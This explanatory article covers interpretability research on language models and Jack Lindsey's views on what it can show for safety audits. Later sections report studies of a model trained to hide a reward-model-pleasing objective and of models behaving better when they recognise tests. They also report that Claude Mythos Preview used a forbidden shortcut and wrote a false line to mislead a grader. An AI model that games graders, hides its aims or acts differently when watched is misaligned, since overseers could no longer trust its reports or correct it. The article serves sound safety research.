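# Jack Lindsey on what interpretability can and cannot reveal for AI safety

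## Who Jack Lindsey is and how researchers look inside language models

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it predicts text well. Developers do not write the rules it uses to choose words, and nobody can tell why a model gave a particular answer simply by reading those numbers. Interpretability is the study of how computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. It matters for AI safety because developers who can only observe a model's behaviour have to hope that it will behave the same way when nobody is watching.

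Jack Lindsey works on this problem at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He did a PhD at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience and joined Anthropic in about 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the internal steps by which one Claude model reaches its answers. Lindsey is the first of its 27 authors. He now leads the "model psych" team within Anthropic's interpretability group. In his profile at MATS, an AI safety research programme (*Jack Lindsey*), he lists the team's subjects as introspection, situational awareness, personas and representations of emotion, and says it also uses its techniques to audit Anthropic's production models.

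In the podcast interview *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, Lindsey (2026) gave his father and interviewer, Brink Lindsey, a practical reason for leaving neuroscience. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, and has to get the animal to do the task. With a language model, a researcher can record every neuron on any task, as often as they like. Yet he also said that "we still don't really understand what's going on inside language models".

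### From text to activations

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. One prompt that Lindsey and colleagues used is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model looks up a long list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every list. The list at the position of "Dallas" mostly represents just the word itself at first, then gains information about the word and its context. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token it could write next. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model in the study, correctly continues with "Austin". The model then adds the new token to the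 input and repeats the process.

A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. Without it nothing about Dallas could reach the word "is", where the model has to produce the answer. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately, using a large collection of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted combination of the numbers in the list and responds strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others. It then adds its own fixed pattern of numbers back into the list, scaled by the strength of its response. Leaving out some technical steps, if *x* is the list at one position after attention has done its work, the MLP replaces it with

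*x* + *g*₁(*x*)*w*₁ + *g*₂(*x*)*w*₂ + …

where *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the response of neuron *i* and *w*ᵢ is the pattern it writes.

The patterns *w*ᵢ are among the model's weights, which are set during training and then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The responses *g*ᵢ(*x*) and the lists are activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Lindsey can record activations in full, but they come without labels.

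### Why single neurons are hard to read

Early attempts to label a neuron by collecting the inputs that make it fire often found that those inputs had nothing in common. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for several years their leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

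In a toy example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts rarely occur together. Each concept is assigned a direction 120 degrees from the other two, so the neurons take the values (1, 0) for the first concept, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third. A later layer can test for a concept by multiplying the current values by that concept's direction and adding up the results. When only the first concept is present, its test gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. When two concepts are present, each of their tests gives only 0.5, and when all three are present, the values cancel to zero. Unlike the later layer, a person who looks only at the first neuron can't tell the second concept from the third, because both give it a value of −0.5.

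On this account, researchers need to read patterns across neurons. A feature is a pattern of activations that appears to stand for one concept, though Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". On the podcast, Lindsey's examples of concepts ranged from rabbits and the number seven to strategic manipulation and AI seizing power from humans. He often says "neurons" there, but explains that this is shorthand for populations of neurons, which the papers would treat as features.

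### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody has a list of a model's features in advance, so researchers train a second, simpler network to propose one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a list of activations *x* and converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature. In a common version, training minimises

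‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and the number λ sets the balance between the two. The cheapest solution tends to give a direction of its own to anything that recurs in the data, such as mentions of Texas.

This formula doesn't specify what any feature means, so people or other language models label each feature afterwards by reading the passages in which it is most active. A label is therefore a guess, and researchers usually check it by intervening on the feature. In one Anthropic demonstration that Lindsey recounts, researchers strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about little else. That is decent evidence that the pattern does what its label suggests, but it doesn't show whether the SAE has missed other patterns.

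*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper that accompanied the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, used a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the activations it is given, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can stand in for the layer's neurons. In the paper's cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training again balances two terms, the squared reconstruction error summed over the layers and a sparsity penalty that levels off as a feature grows stronger. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at any one token. Attribution graphs are built from these features and show which ones influenced which others on one prompt.

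### Were neurons so bad after all?

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) He calls the essay a working hypothesis. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. He credits better tools and newer models for the difference, and he thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that expanded to detect related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". He also warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak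 activations and what one counts as a single thing.

Part of the change comes from looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John, the Gospel writer. Its inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a single readable neuron seldom accounts for all of a piece of knowledge.

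The number of neurons a reader would have to follow is a separate question. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. In one model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks raised the prediction error by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grows about twentyfold.

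These findings are compatible. If they all hold up, individual neurons are easier to read than most of the field believed, and a large model still uses far more of them per token than a small one. Labelling neurons would then be less of an obstacle, but following a whole computation would remain about as hard as before. This would weaken Lindsey's position little, since a pattern of activity can be informative whether or not the neurons in it are readable.

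His team has added tools that rely on neither neurons nor SAEs. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improvement to the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number would change if each earlier number changed slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many token positions, and the new version removes much of the noise by grouping similar activations first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, trained an activation verbalizer, a model that describes another model's activations in ordinary language, and a second model that tries to rebuild the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction presumably means that the description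 carries more information. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the team checked its case studies with independent methods.

### White-box and black-box methods

Safety researchers call a model misaligned when it acts on aims or dispositions that its developers did not intend, rather than just failing at a task. In Lindsey's podcast example, a coding model passes six of seven tests and then deletes the seventh. An audit is a deliberate search for such behaviour, usually before a company releases a model. Lindsey says most of the work in Anthropic's audits is putting the model into many situations and watching what it does. Testers check whether it resists misuse and how it handles sensitive conversations. They also build scenarios in which the model could sabotage a company to avoid being shut down.

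All of that is black-box testing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) uses "black-box" for methods that read a model's outputs and written reasoning, and "white-box" for methods that inspect its internal activations. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that the model produces, not a view of its internals, and it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

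Black-box methods are a good place to begin because harm comes from what a model does, and behavioural tests measure that directly, without any theory of features. Outside researchers can also run many of these tests without access to the weights. But two models can behave identically in every test for different reasons, and only one of them may continue to behave well after release. For instance, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. If it never mentions the test, someone who reads only its text has little evidence that this has happened.

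White-box methods can in principle pick up that difference, but they introduce their own errors. A feature's label may be wrong, or the tool may have no feature for the thing that matters, and the auditor may be reassured by seeing nothing. It is therefore best to follow up an alarming activation with more behavioural tests, and to look inside the model when it behaves strangely. Lindsey makes the fairly modest claim in the podcast that interpretability adds "another dimension" to the other tests.

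### Lindsey's public statements

Four sets of public statements contain most of what Lindsey has said about how far this work can go and what it offers to safety:

- On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, both joint papers, and Lindsey posted a thread about the work under his own name.
- In September 2025 he posted a thread of his own on the white-box audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.
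- In April 2026 he discussed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too capable in cybersecurity for public release, in a thread and in the podcast with his father, speaking for himself in both.
- On 3 December 2026 he published the priorities update, which carries his name alone but speaks as "we" for the interpretability team, and which announces a shift towards research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

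Lindsey uses his own words in the threads and the podcast, but the experiments behind them were team efforts. The joint papers are weaker evidence of his personal opinion, because a sentence in them may be a compromise among many people. This is especially true of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), where Lindsey is one of more than twenty authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, several universities and elsewhere.

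## How much of a model's computation attribution graphs explain

The plainest estimate of how often circuit tracing works comes from one of those joint papers, in which Lindsey and colleagues reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they had tried. This is a share of prompts, and the tools explain far less than a quarter of what the model does. The two March 2025 papers give several other figures for how much the method captures, and each depends on a different step in building a graph.

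### Building a graph for one prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model first worked out that the state is Texas or had memorised that "Austin" tends to follow such sentences.

The researchers first train a CLT, using about 16 billion tokens for Haiku. They then substitute it for the model's MLP layers to create the replacement model. When run on its own, the replacement model drifts from the original because a small error in one layer changes the next layer's input.

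To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy at every layer and token by measuring what the CLT failed to reproduce there and adding it back as an error node. They also record the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and some scaling factors from the original model's run and hold them fixed. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output because the researchers built it to. It works only for that prompt because the error terms are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

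With those parts frozen, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight onto a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The attribution graph records these contributions, starting from the prompt's tokens and the error nodes and ending at the output token.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and connections about five-hundredfold. That can still leave hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both routes lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly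 to "Austin", a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The attribution graph describes a copy of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself by inhibiting the "Dallas" features. The "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step for the state.

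These tests are somewhat easier to pass than they look. The way the researchers intervene almost guarantees that a feature's direct effects on other features will match the graph, so the useful evidence comes from the later effects, especially those on the answer. The researchers also often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero changes too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture the mechanisms only partly.

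### What the coverage figures measure

The "quarter" is the share of prompts from which the researchers felt they had learned something. Even for those prompts, Lindsey and colleagues say their discoveries cover only "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". Neither the "quarter" nor the "small fraction" is a measurement of how much of the model's computation the graphs explain.

An 18-layer research model with its MLPs fully replaced and no error correction chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. However, the research model was not Haiku, and a replacement model can choose the same token as the original through different computations.

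Reconstruction error measures how much the CLT's estimate of the MLP outputs differs from the actual outputs. It was 11.5% for the largest CLT on the research model and 21.7% for the largest on Haiku.

The two graph scores come closest to measuring the share of a model's computation that a graph explains, at least for a single prompt. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates the definitions from the methods paper. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through an error node.

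Suppose an output gets 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets 0.5 from the prompt's tokens and 0.5 from another error node. Only one route runs cleanly from tokens to output, so

replacement = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

For completeness, the output node has weight 1 and is 0.8 explained. The feature has weight 0.8, its influence on the output, and is 0.5 explained:

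completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67

The same graph scores two-thirds on completeness and two-fifths on replacement. The gap grows with longer chains. If three steps in a row are each 80% explained, completeness stays at 0.8 but replacement falls to about 0.51.

With a cross-layer transcoder, one graph from the research model, for a sentence ending in "telephone", had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly the same at 0.78, but replacement dropped to 0.37. Cross-layer features can skip over layers, so paths are shorter and errors have fewer places to enter.

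A graph could score perfectly on both measures and still leave a lot unexplained. Neither score covers how the frozen attention patterns arise, and a feature counts as explained even if no one can say what it means.

### Where the graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate most of these problems with their own failures. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request disguised with garbled spelling. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, but almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They call such unobserved mechanisms "dark matter", and think the CLT did badly here because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is a problem for safety work, which often involves unusual inputs.

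Frozen attention caused a different failure on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the model's answer, "B", to features tied to that option. It did not show how the model identified B, 1945, as correct, because attention made that selection. The researchers investigated manually and found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, but they could only guess at much of the mechanism.

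Anthropic's team took up this problem in July 2025 with QK attributions, named after the "query" position, which receives information, and the "key" position, which can supply it. An attention head scores each pair of positions by multiplying their two lists of numbers together with a fixed table of weights. If each list is a sum of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For the history question, an informative pair might be "answer this question" at the end of the prompt and "correct answer" at option B. As anticipated in the methods paper, the number of pairs is a drawback. With a hundred active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for just one pair of positions.

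A graph also shows only active features, though an inactive one may matter more. By default, Haiku activates features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes something up, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The team found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Comparing prompts works well when researchers already suspect something, but it loses some of the appeal of a tool meant to show them what they didn't expect.

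Making the CLT bigger captures more of the model but tends to split concepts into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. The features also became less general as the CLT grew. Grouping features by hand helps on a single prompt but makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

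The remaining problem, mechanistic faithfulness, is in some ways the most serious, because an unfaithful graph can look complete. To measure it in the research model, the team disturbed the corrected copy and the original in the same way and compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The match worsened with each further layer, and larger CLTs did slightly worse than smaller ones. Single links were more reliable. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off.

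Part of the problem may come from the cross-layer design. An early feature can write to every later layer with little extra penalty, as Zhuo and colleagues note, so training may lead it to replace computation that the original model does in later layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, per-layer transcoders showed features for the two places reinforcing each other over many layers. The CLT reduced this chain to a few first-layer features. This made the graph easier to read, but if the original model does use the longer chain, the graph misrepresents its steps.

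This limits what a developer could claim when a search finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues say such a result would give only a "very modest update against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous". To use invented numbers, suppose auditors put a 10% chance on a hidden problem, and their search would find it one time in four and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still 7.7%. With a search that would find the problem nine times in ten, the chance would fall to about 1%. A positive finding is much more informative, since the auditors can intervene on the suspicious features and see whether the behaviour changes.

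### Replications and later results

Other researchers have since applied the method to open models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used CLT graphs to study how models handle different languages, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used transcoder graphs to study planning. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reproduced the behaviour of earlier CLTs on two small models. In November 2026 Zhuo and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, trained CLTs on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. They followed training advice that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published in *the circuits research landscape* (2025).

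| Work | Model | Replacement | Completeness | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 0.61 (one graph) | 0.80 (one graph) | 11.5% |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | 20–30% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.617 (100 prompts) | 0.902 (100 prompts) | 27% |

The rows show that outside groups can get the method to work, but not whether it is improving, because they use different prompts and CLT sizes. The scores also depend on how many features a CLT can use. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the CLT with the worst reconstruction error came second on replacement, apparently because it had about 25% more active features per token than the CLT that came first.

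Their scaling results are less encouraging. Each doubling of the number of features cut the unexplained share by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the share would take roughly 76 times as many features, though the tests covered only a fourfold range. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct, with around 40% unexplained in the worst of them. Those layers are also where Ameisen and colleagues found many of the more abstract features, the ones a safety investigator would most want to see.

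### Cost and labour

Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and three times the training text, they estimated 3,844 hours, about 18 times as long for a model four and a half times the size. The part of a CLT that writes to later layers grows with the square of the number of layers, and Zhuo and colleagues say that the amount of computation required kept them from going larger, even after they made training 2.9 times faster. None of these works estimates the cost of a CLT for one of today's strongest models. A large company could presumably afford it, though it might have to repeat the work for each new model.

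People's time may be the tighter limit. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can see the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting validation. At that rate, a thousand prompts would take one person roughly six months to a year of full-time work. Each graph also explains only one output token, and a model may write thousands during a task. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) aims to make longer texts manageable by averaging features over a whole turn of conversation, and tests this on conversations of up to six turns.

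Automation would help a great deal. Ameisen and colleagues had found that no automatic method could group features well enough, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate that step. But labels can be wrong even on easy material. In arithmetic, where the researchers could check every case, they found that they had labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually meant "6 + 9". Researchers have no comparable set of correct answers for checking features about refusal or deception.

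### Is full reverse engineering still worth attempting?

Lindsey's team was already cautious about this in 2025. The joint paper called its method a "stepping stone" and said CLTs were probably not the best long-term way to describe a model. Its most consistent finding was that even simple answers seemed to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". The December 2026 priorities update moves further away from trying to decompose models fully.

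Others think the larger goal is within reach. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding ever simpler and more faithful circuits, and that a real understanding of mechanisms makes it much easier to tell what is going on. In *on optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire looks forward to tracing problems in a model to their root causes and fixing them with precise edits. The most specific reason for hope is Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main function.

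If that is right, researchers could build graphs from the model's own neurons. They wouldn't have to train a CLT or wonder whether the units in the graph exist in the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from SAE features. This supports using neurons, contrary to the 2025 claim by Sharkey and colleagues, including Lindsey, that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components".

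In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, work supported by Anthropic's fellows programme, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many features across 13 open transcoders were close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. They also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of a Gemma model, changing only the random starting point. Two transcoders with a million features each shared only about 22,000, close to the 20,480 you get by counting each neuron in that layer twice, once for its positive side and once for its negative. Most of the other features seem to depend on the starting point, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to remove the dark matter just by training larger transcoders.

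They also found that the most active neurons, after a small trained correction, predicted the original model's output better than transcoders did, despite reconstructing the activations less accurately. Some of the detail lost in reconstruction may therefore have no effect on what the model writes, so a reconstruction error of 21.7% doesn't mean that 21.7% of the computation that matters is missing.

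Transcoders do better than neurons on some tests, however. On 1,500 common two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded to its phrase about three-quarters of the time, and the chosen neuron almost never did. Keeping every neuron automatically gives a replacement score of 1, but the graph is then far too large to read. It is harder to cover much of the computation in a graph small enough to follow. When Shabalin and Piotrowski limited transcoders and neurons to between 10 and 100 units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, though some other transcoders did not.

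The neuron results are therefore evidence mainly against CLTs. Building graphs from neurons may remove one source of unfaithfulness, but the problem of attention remains. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main tests also cover only models of up to 27 billion parameters that use all their neurons on every token, whereas most open frontier models send each token through only some of their sub-networks.

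## What reading a model's internals adds to a safety audit

An auditor can learn something useful from a model's activations without a complete account of its computation. For instance, signs that a model represents a scenario as a possible test are useful even if nobody can trace how that representation arose. Lindsey's case for interpretability in safety work rests mostly on such findings. They come from single features, directions and verbalizers, and attribution graphs only occasionally support them. He presents reading internals as a complement to reading outputs. On the podcast, he describes his job in an audit as checking whether the model is having "spooky thoughts" that its text wouldn't reveal.

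Lindsey also says a model's text is getting harder to judge. When he audited Claude Mythos Preview's work, he found operating-system tricks he had never seen. Learning enough to follow what the model had done had become one of the harder parts of his job. An auditor could at least use an internal signal to decide where to look.

### The hidden-objective game

In March 2025 Anthropic tested auditing on a model that one group of researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, tried to find it.

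The objective involved reward models, the automatic scorers that stand in for human judgement during training. Researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. It began acting on the other five too, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. To succeed, a team had to discover both that aim and the odd habits it produced.

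Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, behavioural attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, the game can't show whether white-box access to the model or access to the data made the difference.

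Later experiments suggest that the SAE's training data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that automated auditors could find the objective with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the invented documents. The SAE may have worked partly as a way to search for incriminating text. That would still help a developer, who has the training data, but would help an outside auditor much less.

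### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the fake tests

Six months later Lindsey's team audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Nobody had planted a flaw in this model, so the team had no correct answer to check its findings against. The model scored very well on tests of misaligned behaviour, and the team wanted to know whether this was because it recognised them as tests.

They compared how strongly the model's features responded to such scenarios early and late in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Features related to fake or suspicious content were among those that had grown most. To see whether this affected behaviour, the team suppressed evaluation awareness while the model worked. In simplified form, the intervention replaces the activations *h* with

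*h* − α*v*

where *v* is a direction that represents "this is a test" and α sets how hard to push against it.

In one set of tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when the team suppressed features linked to recognising a test. Suppressing randomly chosen features had a smaller effect, which makes it less likely that the team had simply disrupted the model. Black-box testing had already shown that the model sometimes said it suspected a test and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. The intervention added evidence that recognising the test caused at least part of the model's good behaviour.

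The 8% was measured in scenarios designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5, with one of its internal patterns forcibly removed, a state that training never produced. It therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The intervention may also have removed some of the model's ordinary caution about suspicious requests, because that caution could overlap with the direction for "this looks fake". A model with less of that caution might well behave worse in real situations too.

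### Mythos Preview during training

For Mythos Preview, auditors also looked at the training process. The model's system card, the safety report Anthropic published with it, describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Much of this work used an SAE applied to a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The auditors identified the features that mattered in a given episode by estimating how much the output would change if each feature were slightly stronger or weaker.

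The audit found signs of evaluation awareness on 7.6% of turns. It also found episodes in which the model's internals pointed to concealment but its stated reasons did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one in which the instructions for a programming task ruled out a particular shortcut. Mythos Preview used the shortcut anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. An activation verbalizer described the model as thinking about how a grader would judge the work and using the false line to mislead that grader, though the model mentioned neither in what it wrote.

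A careful reader of the program could have caught the false line. The activations added evidence about why it was there. That evidence matters because a developer would fix a careless mistake differently from an attempt to fool the grader.

Feature labels are a weak point in such arguments because they are guesses. A "strategic manipulation" feature might be active when a model manipulates someone, reads about manipulation, or considers manipulating someone and decides not to. Strongly activating a "bad" feature can even inhibit the behaviour it is named after, possibly because the feature partly represents recognition that an act is wrong, so strengthening it makes the model stop. If so, a monitor that treats more activity as more danger would sometimes raise an alarm when the model was about to behave well, and a developer who trained the feature away might remove something that restrains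 the model.

### Turning activations into sentences

Activation verbalizers avoid labels by describing each activation in a few short paragraphs. In the natural language autoencoder (NLA) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, the verbalizer and its partner, the reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces its best guess *ĥ* at the original. The verbalizer's reward is essentially

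−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

so it learns to write descriptions that help the reconstructor guess well.

This reward does not require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Reconstruction typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

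The most persuasive case comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that, well before it began to reply, the model had inferred from weak cues that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so they could confirm the problem without having to trust the verbalizer.

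Evaluation awareness is harder to check because nobody can directly observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer's descriptions changed when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. The rate on real coding sessions was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged. Noqta, a technology site, reports rates of 26% for a coding benchmark and under 1% for conversations from Claude's users.

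The exception was a scenario that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, where the verbalizer found *less* awareness than the model openly expressed in its reasoning. Most of the 50 sampled tokens fell elsewhere in a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the open statement didn't mention it. An auditor who relied on the verbalizer would have missed that statement, so the lack of a thought in the verbalizer's descriptions is poor evidence that the model didn't have it.

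### How much a verbalizer helps an auditor

The team also reused the hidden-objective model, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. According to Noqta, agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% for the baselines. They could succeed without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. SAEs did not reliably help in any set-up. These rates can't be compared directly with the human result of three teams out of four, because the investigators, tools and scoring all differed.

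An agent with a verbalizer still failed at least 85% of the time. Auditors could run it repeatedly, and if each run independently succeeded 13% of the time, ten runs would give about a 75% chance of at least one correct report. But the auditors would then have to recognise the correct report among about nine wrong ones, and on a real model they would not know whether there was anything to find.

Two details from the experiment make the result look more fragile. When agents could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, the search worked well and the verbalizer added nothing. The choice of layer mattered too. A verbalizer trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to use, but auditors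 of a new model would have to guess or train several verbalizers.

Verbalizers also produce false claims. Given a text about Korean royal history, one named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text. They had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

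Good reconstruction also does not prove that a verbalizer's statements are true. When researchers initialised a verbalizer for the open model Qwen2.5-7B with implausible descriptions, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible after training, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a verbalizer initialised with sensible ones. The verbalizer and the model that reconstructs activations from its statements can apparently develop a private code in which false sentences carry real information. The statements of Claude's verbalizers may therefore be plausible partly because of the guesses that Opus 4.5 supplied at the start.

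A related worry is that a verbalizer may report its own knowledge instead of the target model's. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that earlier methods could do well on standard benchmarks without any access to the target model's internals, and that the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's own knowledge. The Russian case is reassuring on this point because the prediction turned out to be right, but a one-off report that a model "knows" it is deceiving someone lacks that confirmation.

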